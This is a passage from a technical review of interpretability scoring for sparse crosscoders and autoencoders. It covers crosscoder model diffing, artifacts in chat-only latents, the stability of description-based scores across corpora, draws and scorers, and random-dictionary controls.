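Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the design at Anthropic. Let x_ℓ be the activation at place ℓ, where a place is a layer, a model or a layer of a particular model. The crosscoder computes

h = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_ℓ x_ℓ + b)

x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ h + c_ℓ

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖x_ℓ − x̂_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i h_i Σ_ℓ ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖

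Each place ℓ has its own encoder matrix W_ℓ, decoder matrix D_ℓ and decoder bias c_ℓ, but all places share the latent strengths h. The vector d_{ℓ,i} is the decoder direction of latent i at place ℓ. If a latent has zero bias and its readouts at three layers are 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3, they sum to a shared strength of 2.0. The latent then adds 2.0 times its decoder direction at each layer to that layer's reconstruction.

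A latent's decoder directions can differ in length, and each length shows how much the latent writes to that layer or model. The penalty multiplies the latent's strength by the sum of these lengths, so the directions don't need a fixed length as they do in the basic autoencoder. If the penalty has weight λ, a latent with strength 2 and decoder lengths of 1 and 0.5 adds 2 × 1.5 × λ = 3λ to the loss.

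Summing the lengths also encourages each latent to write to only one layer or model. The alternative is to join a latent's directions into one long vector and penalise that vector's length. Suppose a latent writes to one model with length 1 and could also write to a second with length 0.1. Writing to both would raise the sum of the lengths by 0.1, but the joint length by only 0.005. Training with the sum therefore sets many small directions to zero.

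Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder, trained on all 18 layers of a model, with 18 autoencoders, one for each layer. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, but at large budgets it needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss. They did not test interpretability systematically, but their impression was that crosscoder latents were about as interpretable as autoencoder latents, and that a latent strongest at one layer resembled those of an autoencoder trained there. A large gap in scores would be surprising, but they could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points.

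### Latents that seem to belong to one model

A crosscoder can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found four to five thousand latents exclusive to each. Most of these had no obvious meaning.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025) that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. They suggest this happens because latents are scarce. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive latent has to cover more cases to reduce the loss as much. In artificial data with 700 true features, the exclusive latents in a crosscoder with 1,024 latents fired unusually often. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared.

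The remedy was to reserve 10,000 of about 250,000 latents for shared patterns and cut the penalty on those to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual value. The exclusive latents then fired less often, and most of them seemed to respond to a single thing, judging by inspection without description scores.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found a different problem, which is that many exclusive latents aren't exclusive at all. They trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Both had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. They classified each latent by the relative length of its decoder directions:

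Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Δ is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when a latent writes only to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

The L1 penalty can make a shared pattern look chat-only in two ways. The first is complete shrinkage, where the pattern is weaker in the base model than in the chat model and the penalty reduces the latent's base direction to zero. The pattern then remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

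In latent decoupling, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent replace one shared latent. Suppose the shared latent has strength 2 and two decoder directions of length 1, for a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) × λ = 4λ. Two exclusive latents, each with strength 2 and one direction of length 1, give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, so the L1 loss does not favour either solution. BatchTopK favours the shared solution because it uses one active latent instead of two.

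To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues measured how well each latent's chat direction explains the activations of each model. They found the factor β by which to scale the latent's contribution so that it best fits the base activations, did the same for the chat activations, and took the ratio β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the pattern is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They also calculated the ratio separately for the reconstruction errors, which reveals shrinkage, and for the reconstructions, which reveals decoupling.

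| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |

In four other pairs of models, between 50 and 98 percent of the L1 crosscoder's supposedly fine-tuned-only latents had a ratio above 0.6, compared with at most 13 percent for the BatchTopK crosscoder. In two of those pairs, the BatchTopK crosscoder had no supposedly fine-tuned-only latents, so its rate of zero is uninformative.

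### Scores by specificity to the chat model

Minder and colleagues scored the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a description of each latent from 30 activating passages, ten from each third of its activation range. The detection test used 30 new activating passages chosen in the same way. The researchers then grouped the latents by how strongly shrinkage and decoupling affected them.

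| Group of latents | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Least affected, most specific to the chat model | Similar to BatchTopK | Similar to L1 |
| Most affected, least specific to the chat model | Significantly lower | About the same as the other groups |

The scores are plotted but not listed. Noise from the choice of latents is probably not a serious problem. If scores vary as much as in Chanin's measurements, even 300 latents per group could be enough to detect a difference of about 0.02. But there was only one training run of each kind.

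The low scores in the L1 crosscoder may come from firing rates rather than from the misattribution. Among its chat-only latents, the shrinkage ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with firing rate, and latents that fire often tend to be harder to describe. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation. Comparing affected and unaffected latents with similar firing rates would help distinguish the two explanations.

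The two sets of latents also differ in kind, because only 134 BatchTopK latents meet the chat-only criterion. The other 96 percent or so in the comparison merely write more to the chat model than to the base model. Including them gives both crosscoders the same number of latents, but it makes the result weak evidence about chat-only latents.

As with the general latents of a Matryoshka autoencoder, the difference would barely change a standard mean score. About 4 percent of the L1 crosscoder's latents are chat-only, so if the L1 penalty lowered the scores of half of them by 0.1, the overall mean would fall by only 0.002. But someone using a crosscoder to find out what chat-tuning changed would look mainly at the chat-only latents.

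### Contrast passages about the same subject

Detection tests usually use randomly chosen non-activating passages. Minder and colleagues instead joined each latent's activating passages into one text and used a small embedding model to represent its meaning as a vector. They chose the non-activating passages with the most similar vectors.

Two of their chat latents illustrate the effect. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and the other to unethical content based on stereotypes. The stereotype latent fires with a strength of 47.9 on a message from a user who dislikes French people, but not on a question about building a bomb. An explainer might describe it as "offensive or dangerous messages". Testing that description on questions about bombs would show that it is too broad, but testing it on random web passages rarely would.

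If similar passages raised a scorer's false alarm rate from 10 to 50 percent, its accuracy on a balanced test would fall by 0.20. The real effect on crosscoder scores is unknown, because Minder and colleagues did not publish scores for the same latents with random passages. Their scores therefore shouldn't be compared with ordinary detection scores for autoencoders.

Similar passages probably make the test harder for some latents than for others. If a latent responds to a subject, the nearest passages will share that subject. But if it fires on a comma in texts about many subjects, the joined text has no single subject, and the nearest passages may be hardly more difficult than random ones. If two designs have different shares of these two kinds of latent, changing the contrast passages could therefore change which design scores higher.

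In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40 percent of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The description "markers in a conversation" would easily distinguish such a latent's passages from web text, but not from other conversations, which contain the same markers.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a different standard, counting a latent as interpretable if Claude Opus 4.1 classifies at least 80 percent of its test passages correctly. The share of latents that meet this threshold can't be compared with a mean score, and harder contrast passages would lower it even if the latents stayed the same.

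### A penalty on interactions between latents

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) used description scores to check for side effects of a new training penalty. Several latents usually contribute to the input of one MLP neuron, which makes the neuron's response hard to predict from any one of them. At each neuron and token, the penalty sums the absolute contributions of all latents except the largest contributor. If three latents contribute 3, 1 and −0.5, the penalty is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the largest contribution is 3/4.5, or 67 percent, of the absolute total.

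The main experiment used a model with 33 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 latents, used BatchTopK with k = 20, and reconstructed activations at 17 places. A strong penalty raised the largest latent's average share from 30 percent without the penalty to 80 percent, and increased reconstruction loss by about 20 percent.

GPT-4o described each latent from ten of its most strongly activating tokens and 15 tokens that did not activate it, each with five tokens of context on either side. The test used ten new strongly activating tokens and 15 random ones. Sensitivity means recall, and specificity is the share of non-activating tokens that the scorer correctly rejects.

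| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Mean specificity | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Latents with sensitivity above 0.9 | 52.0% | 48.1% |
| Latents with specificity above 0.9 | 68.4% | 68.9% |

In a test with ten activating and 15 other tokens, these means give an accuracy of 0.906 without the penalty and 0.904 with it. The drop in sensitivity may still be real, because sensitivity had a standard deviation of 0.16 across latents, and with nearly all 1,536 latents scored, chance would rarely produce a difference above about 0.011. Slightly narrower descriptions could explain both the lower sensitivity and the higher specificity. Because the comparison uses only one crosscoder of each kind, the difference could also come from variation between training runs.

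The study concludes that the penalty doesn't compromise interpretability. The scores support this for strong activations and random contrast tokens, but the penalty had drawbacks that the scores don't measure. With the penalty, reconstructions in the model's second layer recovered only half as much of the prediction loss as without it.

The penalty also seems to produce more near-duplicates. *Interactions between crosscoder features* lists the most similar latent pairs, of which 19 have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the penalty and three without it. In one such pair, both latents are for the verb "play" in descriptions of leisure. Random contrast tokens can't reveal this kind of overlap.

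### Why crosscoders are hard to compare with autoencoders

No published study appears to have scored crosscoders and autoencoders with one procedure at matched width and L0. One difficulty is deciding what counts as matched. According to Lindsey and colleagues, training a crosscoder with F latents on L layers takes as much compute as training L autoencoders with F latents each. To compare autoencoders with a crosscoder that has 180,000 latents and covers 18 layers, a researcher could train 18 autoencoders with 180,000 latents each to match compute, or with 10,000 each to match the total number of latents. Wider dictionaries often score higher, so this choice could determine which method scores better.

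L0 is also ambiguous, because one active crosscoder latent can serve all 18 layers, while separate autoencoders may each need their own copy of it. At equal L0 per dictionary, the autoencoders therefore have up to 18 times as many active latents in total as the crosscoder.

These copies also affect the mean score. In a hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features persist across five layers and a third exists in only three of them. Separate autoencoders would have 13 latents for these features, and an ideal crosscoder would have three. Suppose descriptions of the two persistent features score 0.9 and those of the third score 0.6, whichever dictionary they come from. The crosscoder's mean is 0.80, and the autoencoders' mean is (10 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6)/13, or 0.83. The autoencoders' mean is higher only because it counts each persistent feature five times and the third feature three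 times.

Crosscoders could have an advantage because they pool evidence from several places. In the toy example for gated autoencoders, a latent with a readout of 2 for its feature and a cut-off of 1 still fired 16 percent of the time when the feature was absent. Suppose a crosscoder latent has the same readout at each of four layers, with independent noise. The summed readout is then 8 when the feature is present and has an SD of 2 when it is absent, so a cut-off of 4 reduces false firings to about 2 percent. If the noise is identical at all four layers, pooling does not help. Neighbouring layers share much of the residual stream, so the benefit is probably somewhere between these two cases. Pooling could also lower scores if a latent combines different patterns from different layers.

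A latent with a single firing pattern can also have different effects in different layers or models. Lindsey and colleagues found that decoder directions often changed considerably between layers, even where a latent remained strong. In their comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, a few thousand shared latents had nearly unrelated or opposed decoder directions in the two models. A description can predict when such a latent fires without capturing that difference.

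A useful control would be an autoencoder trained on the concatenated activations from all the layers or models that the crosscoder reads. Minder and colleagues point out that an L1 crosscoder differs from this autoencoder only in its sparsity penalty, which uses the sum of the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors instead of the length of the concatenated vector. Comparing the control with single-layer autoencoders would measure the effect of handling several layers together, and comparing it with the crosscoder would isolate the effect of the penalty.

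The Gemma Scope 2 collection contains dictionaries for part of this comparison, although its published interpretability scores cover only residual-stream autoencoders. For each of five Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers and single-layer autoencoders at the same layers. A crosscoder with 256,000 latents and a target L0 of 50 could be compared with four residual-stream autoencoders that each have 64,000 latents and a target L0 of 10. Together, the four autoencoders would have the same width as the crosscoder and a similar target L0 of 40.

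These crosscoders are "weakly causal": each latent reads only one layer but can write to that layer and later ones. The comparison would therefore show how sharing decoders affects scores when latents don't pool evidence across layers. Like the collection's cross-layer transcoders, these crosscoders started from selected single-layer latents, which could affect their scores. Training an ordinary crosscoder on the same four layers would then show how much pooling adds to the scores.

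## The same latents scored with a different corpus, sample or language model

Most of the comparisons so far used the same corpus, explainer and scorer for every dictionary in a study, and the small reseed noise that Chanin measured applies only under that condition. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich changed parts of the scoring procedure one at a time and rescored the same latents. They concluded that these choices together account for more of the variance in scores than the autoencoder's design does. The scores of single latents were very unstable, but the conclusion about designs is weaker than it sounds.

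### What the study varied

Most of the experiments used two BatchTopK autoencoders with k = 160. One is a public dictionary with 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M. The researchers trained the other, which has 65,536 latents, for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. The target for each experiment was about 250 latents that fire at least once in 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. Gemini Flash normally described each latent from the ten passages that activated it most, and it did all the scoring.

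| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Draw | Five random samples of ten passages from a latent's 100 most activating ones |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Wording | The original description and three paraphrases |
| Architecture | BatchTopK, Matryoshka, ReLU |

The study used a fourth score besides simulation, detection and fuzzing. This score, purity, measures whether strong activations are specific to the described concept. The scorer rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, and the researchers discard the ambiguous ones. They then rank the remaining passages by the latent's real activation strength. For each passage that expresses the concept, they calculate what share of the passages ranked at or above it, including itself, express the concept. Purity is the mean of these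 shares, which is known as average precision. If there are four passages and only the first and third express the concept, purity is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83.

### How well latents keep their scores

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how consistently each latent keeps its own score when the procedure changes:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the latents' true scores, and σ²_within is the variance of a single latent's score from one condition to another. The ICC is 1 if every latent keeps its score and close to 0 if the scores change at random. It can also be low because the latents are all about equally easy to describe, even if the test is fairly precise.

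In the table, each pair of numbers gives Pythia first and Apertus second. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
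| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly changed when the description was reworded but its meaning and the test passages stayed the same, so the scorer itself is fairly consistent on those two tests. Most of the instability must therefore come from the passages. For example, Gemini Flash described one Pythia latent in nearly the same words in all five draws, as algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the latent's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

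With detection on Pythia, the ten highest-scoring latents from each of two draws had less than one latent in common on average, compared with about nine after rewording.

A latent can mean different things in different kinds of text, so a low ICC between corpora is not always a fault of the test. Gemini Flash described one Pythia latent as being about bacterial species on the Pile and about computer viruses on GitHub code. But the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text, so this can't be the whole explanation.

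The researchers advise against relying on fuzzing alone, because it was unstable under every change. But their mean fuzzing scores were barely above chance in all conditions, at 0.51 to 0.57. Their version of the test evidently distinguished good descriptions from bad ones very poorly, so its ICC was very unlikely to be high. The advice shouldn't extend to the original version by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, which agreed better with human ratings than detection or simulation did.

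### Why the correlation between draws is negative

For simulation and purity, the ICC between draws was slightly below zero. A shared shift in all latents' scores between draws explains this better than van der Ben and colleagues' interpretation that the rankings are less consistent than chance.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show what such a shift does. They write the score of latent i in draw j as

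x_ij = μ + r_i + c_j + v_ij

where μ is the overall mean, r_i is how far latent i's true score lies from it, c_j is a shift that affects every latent in draw j, and v_ij is noise. With k draws, the type of ICC used for the draws then estimates

(σ_r² − σ_c²/k) / (σ_r² + σ_c² + σ_v² − σ_c²/k)

A large enough shift in scores between draws makes this ICC negative even if the latents keep their order. For example, if three latents score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in one draw and 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in another, their order and gaps are identical, but this ICC is 0. Liljequist and colleagues recommend also calculating a consistency ICC, σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_v²), which ignores the shift and is 1 in this example.

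The published means and standard deviations allow a rough correction. For simulation on Pythia, σ_c² is about 0.057, and the average variance within a draw, σ_r² + σ_v², is about 0.072. An ICC of −0.02 then implies a σ_r² of about 0.009 and a consistency ICC of about 0.12. On Apertus, the same calculation gives a consistency ICC of about 0.04. So the latents kept their order only slightly better than chance.

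### A shift that random sampling can't explain

These are the mean simulation scores in the five draws:

| Model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

If each latent had its own random sample of passages, chance differences would mostly average out. The Pythia means cover 239 latents whose scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.35, so each mean should vary by only about 0.02, but the observed range is 0.65. The two models also share no latents, yet their scores rise and fall together, so the cause is probably in the procedure.

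One possible explanation is that a shared random seed picked the same ranks in the same order for every latent. If a draw listed stronger passages first, and Gemini Flash tended to give higher numbers near the start of a list, every latent's correlation would rise. Purity shifted similarly in both models, but detection and fuzzing did not. This fits the explanation because only simulation and purity use the latent's real activation strengths.

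The simulation test also differs from the original. Van der Ben and colleagues describe it as a prediction for every token, but they prompt the model for one number per passage, which leaves far fewer numbers to correlate. If the true correlation is zero, estimates from ten passages have a standard deviation of about 0.33. The scores of different latents in one draw had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35, so chance could account for nearly all the differences between them.

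Sampling only from the 100 most activating passages lowers the correlation further because it narrows the range of activation strengths. For example, a description's predictions might correlate at 0.70 with the real strengths across a wide range of passages. If the standard deviation of the strengths falls to 30 percent of its original value and the prediction errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.28. Some latents also fire too rarely to fill a pool of 100. Only 143 of the 258 Pythia latents that fired on the Pile had ten activating passages. For the rest, the pool must have been much smaller than 100 or have consisted mostly of passages on which the latent barely fires.

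The results for simulation between draws therefore apply mainly to this implementation. The original token-by-token test may be more stable, but the study can't show whether it is.

### How much of the variance is due to architecture

The study's main conclusion rests on a breakdown of the variance in scores. The table gives percentages, again with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
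|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

Architecture accounts for 0 to 3 percent, except in detection on Apertus, where it accounts for 15 percent. These percentages come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different values for some of them, such as 59 instead of 50 for draws in simulation on Pythia and 11 instead of 15 for architecture in detection on Apertus, but the differences don't change the conclusion.

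The percentages also seem to compare two different kinds of variance, which is a more serious problem. Each row adds up to about 100, so the breakdown leaves out the differences between latents, even though the study's statistical model includes them. The researchers could follow the same latent across corpora, draws, explainers and wordings, but not across architectures, because latents in different dictionaries don't correspond.

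The published percentages for simulation on Pythia seem to compare the variance of a single latent's score with the variance between architectures' mean scores. Calculated from the ICCs and standard deviations, the variance of a single latent's score is about 0.12 between draws, 0.11 between corpora, 0.014 between explainers and 0.014 between wordings. The variance between the mean scores of the three architectures is about 0.006. These are 46, 41, 5, 5 and 2 percent of their total, close to the published 50, 38, 5, 4 and 2 percent.

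If so, the architecture column contains a variance between means and the others contain mostly noise in single latents. That noise largely cancels out in a mean over 250 latents, so it says little about whether one can compare the means of two designs. For that purpose, one should ask how far each change moves the mean score. On Pythia, the standard deviations of the means were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
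|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.060 | 0.014 |
| Draw | 0.239 | 0.007 |
| Explainer | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Wording | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Architecture | 0.077 | 0.012 |

Judged by these standard deviations, architecture affected mean detection scores about as much as the corpus did, and more than any other factor. For simulation scores, it mattered more than every factor except the draws, whose effect is suspect. The standard deviations are imprecise because each factor had only two to five versions, but they don't support the claim that architecture has a negligible effect.

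### Cohen's d for the three architectures

van der Ben and colleagues also compared the architectures using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two means by the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (mean_A − mean_B) / s_pooled

s_pooled = √(((n_A − 1)s_A² + (n_B − 1)s_B²) / (n_A + n_B − 2))

On Pythia, the largest difference was in simulation scores, which averaged 0.602 for Matryoshka latents and 0.756 for ReLU latents. The pooled standard deviation is about 0.35, so Cohen's d is −0.44.

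By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* notes that Cohen recommended such cutoffs only when researchers have no better basis for judging an effect. Here, the noise in the means can be calculated and provides a better basis. With n latents in each dictionary, d has a standard error of about √(2/n), or 0.09 for 250 latents. A d of −0.44 is nearly five times that, so the random choice of latents is very unlikely to explain it. In SAEBench, where single latents have a standard deviation of about 0.13, the detectable difference of 0.016 is a d of only 0.12.

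However, the direction of the difference depends on the score. The ReLU autoencoder did better on simulation, but Matryoshka did better on detection, where the published means imply a d of about +0.19. For the same pair, d was 0.01 on fuzzing and −0.10 on purity.

On Apertus, the paper describes all differences between architectures as small, but its mean detection scores of 0.700 for BatchTopK and 0.619 for Matryoshka imply a d of about 0.7. This difference may not be due to architecture. The BatchTopK dictionary scored only 0.617 in the explainer experiment, also on the Pile with Gemini Flash as explainer and scorer. Its simulation and purity scores there were also close to Matryoshka's in the architecture experiment. Some setting probably differed between the two experiments or between the architectures, and the 15 percent share for architecture could come from that.

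The Apertus dictionaries also differed in sparsity. The paper gives a "feature sparsity" of 0.9976 for BatchTopK and 0.9377 for ReLU. If this is the share of latents that are inactive on a token, the BatchTopK dictionary has an L0 of about 157, close to its target of 160. The ReLU dictionary would then be hardly sparse, with an L0 of about 4,100, roughly equal to the activation's 4,096 dimensions. Yet its detection score was 0.618, almost the same as the 0.619 of the Matryoshka dictionary, which has an L0 of about 160. This makes the comparison a poor test of architecture and raises doubts about whether this version of detection can distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones.

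### Stable averages from unstable latents

Chanin's small reseed noise is compatible with the low ICCs because the noise is variation in the mean score, while the ICC measures how consistently individual latents score across draws. On Apertus, the ICC for detection between draws was 0.07, but the five mean scores were between 0.599 and 0.604, with a standard deviation of 0.002. On Pythia, the standard deviation was 0.007. These standard deviations are close to the 0.003 to 0.004 that Chanin found with more latents.

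This stability disappears when the procedure changes in ways that affect all latents. The mean detection score of the same Pythia BatchTopK dictionary ranged from 0.611 in one of the draws to 0.688 on GitHub code, a difference of 0.077, which is almost five times the threshold of 0.016. Its mean simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.75. A study with a fixed procedure can therefore rank the mean scores of its own dictionaries, but readers cannot tell which dictionary is better from a score of 0.65 in one paper and 0.69 in another.

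Scoring every design with the same procedure doesn't guarantee that their ranking would hold under a different one. If moving from the Pile to Wikipedia lowers every design's score by 0.03, the ranking stays the same. But if one design has more latents for code than another, its score could fall further, which could change the ranking. van der Ben and colleagues compared the architectures under only one procedure, so their study can't show how often the ranking changes. Measuring that would require scoring several dictionaries of each design on several corpora.

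### The same latents with another scorer

The ETH Zürich study always used Gemini Flash as the scorer. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several designs using two different scorers. Their own design penalises latents with similar decoder directions for splitting one pattern between them. OrtSAE, another design in the comparison, directly penalises similar decoder directions. All the dictionaries had 65,536 latents and used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers scored 128 latents from each dictionary on 15 passages per latent, first with GPT-5-mini and then with the larger GPT-5.

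| Design | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C²R | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.94 |
| BatchTopK | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.89 |
| OrtSAE | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.81 |
| Matryoshka | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.89 |
| TopK | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.94 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini ranked the designs in the same order. GPT-5's scores were 0.002 to 0.009 lower, so changing the scorer altered the gap between any two designs by at most 0.007. Three human annotators repeated the task for 30 latents and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3 percent of the predictions.

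The matching order is weaker evidence about the designs than it seems. If both models scored the same latents, a sample that happened to favor one design would raise its score with both. With GPT-5-mini, the top four designs' scores are within 0.012 of each other, well below the 0.03 to 0.04 that counts as noise for 128 latents. When Jin and colleagues retrained these four designs with five seeds each, the average scores ranged from 0.930 to 0.931, with Matryoshka and BatchTopK tied for the highest. Only the gap to TopK in the first comparison was large enough to note.

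The retraining also gives a rare indication of how much scores vary between training runs. The reported spread was 0.005 to 0.012, depending on the design. Sampling 128 latents would alone cause a standard deviation of about 0.011, so the training seed probably added little.

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 come from the same company and may make similar mistakes. Switching to an unrelated or much weaker scorer could change the scores more.

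### Scoring without a description

A test that doesn't use a description avoids the variation caused by the explainer and the description's wording. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) proposed two such tests. Like Anthropic's sorting test, both tests rely on examples of text that activates the latent.

In the intruder test, a language model or a person sees five passages and tries to pick the one that does not activate the latent. The other four activate it at a similar strength. Random guessing is right 20 percent of the time. Active tokens are marked in the four passages, and random tokens are marked in the intruder so that it can't be identified by a lack of markers. Repeating the test at ten levels of activation strength shows whether the latent is still recognisable when it fires weakly.

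Paulo and Belrose tried the test on 56 latents from TopK autoencoders for MLP outputs in SmolLM2-135M. The researchers took the test themselves and averaged 65 percent accuracy overall and 78 percent on the strongest activations. Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated at 0.84 with the human scores. Scores from four larger models from different developers correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with each other. Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of only 27 percent, and its scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.65 with those of the other models. Replacing one capable scorer with another therefore seems fairly safe in this test, but using a very small one does not.

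The second test uses a text-embedding model with only 22 million parameters to measure whether a passage that activates the latent is closer in meaning to other activating passages than to non-activating ones. The test is very fast, but its scores correlated at only 0.48 with human intruder scores, probably because the embedding reflects the whole passage and depends little on which token is active.

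The human intruder scores correlated more strongly with fuzzing (0.69) than with detection (0.50). This is another reason not to dismiss fuzzing because of the ETH Zürich results.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that the corpus and the draws caused most of the changes in simulation, detection and purity, while the explainer and the wording were generally more stable. An intruder test leaves out the description, but that would not remove the main source of variation, because the result still depends on which passages the researcher picks. Researchers can reduce the resulting noise by using many passages, as Paulo and Belrose did with 100 questions per latent for the language models.

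### A stability check and what to report

van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers repeat the scoring while changing one factor, preferably the draw because it is cheap, and then calculate two measures. One is the ICC, which should be at least 0.5. The other is the overlap between the lists of highest-scoring latents, which should be at least twice what chance would produce. For two lists A and B of k latents chosen from N, the overlap is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in either:

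J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They take k / (2N − k) as the value of J expected by chance. With k = 10 and N = 239, this is 0.021. Two lists of 10 latents that share two have a J of 2/18, or 0.11, which is about five times the chance value.

The check suits researchers who want to select particular latents, for example to study by hand or to steer a model. It is less suitable for comparing designs. Detection on Apertus fails it with an ICC of 0.07, even though the mean score was stable to within a few thousandths. It would be more useful there to report the mean score from each repetition and check that the difference between designs has the same sign each time and is larger than the variation between repetitions.

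The researchers also recommend that every paper report the following:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- how many activating passages it used and how it selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The list omits the scorer, which the study kept fixed, and the choice of non-activating passages, which can change a score more than any difference between designs. Adding both, along with each dictionary's width and L0, would let readers see whether two studies had run the same test. It would also have made the difference in sparsity between the Apertus dictionaries clearer.

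## Scores of random and scrambled dictionaries

A mean score can be highly repeatable yet have little to do with how good a dictionary is. Researchers can check for this by scoring a control dictionary they know to be bad, usually one in which they have replaced some of the weights with random numbers. If the control scores about as well as a properly trained dictionary, the score can't be trusted to rank two trained ones, which differ far less. If it scores clearly worse, researchers can also use the gap to judge the size of smaller differences.

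A control is informative only if it damages something the score is supposed to measure. Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether random dictionaries score badly, mostly because they randomised different parts.

### A shuffled decoder and a random encoder

Chanin made two bad versions of a Gemma Scope JumpReLU autoencoder with 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so a latent that fires on rivers might write the direction for computer code. The second had random weights and a single firing threshold for all latents. Chanin tuned that threshold on 20,000 tokens to give an L0 of 124.5, close to the original's 124.7.

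Chanin scored each version in three runs, with 200 latents per run. The table's last column gives scores on a SAEBench test that uses the decoder to change a single fact without affecting others.

| Version | Interpretability score | SD | Changing a single fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.010 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.005 | 0.290 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.694 | 0.012 | 0.291 |

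Shuffling the decoder did as much damage as random weights on the editing test, but the interpretability score did not change. This is what the formula for the latents predicts. Whether a latent fires depends on W_E x + b_E and its threshold, and the decoder matrix W_D appears in none of these. The explainer therefore sees the same passages and the scorer faces the same test. (The match to three decimals is luck, because each run draws its own latents, but the true difference is zero.)

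A design that improves only the decoder therefore can't raise this score, however much it improves reconstruction or editing. Changing how the decoder is trained can still affect the score indirectly if it leads the encoder to learn different firing patterns. The skip path in transcoders fits this account, since it improved reconstruction but didn't affect interpretability.

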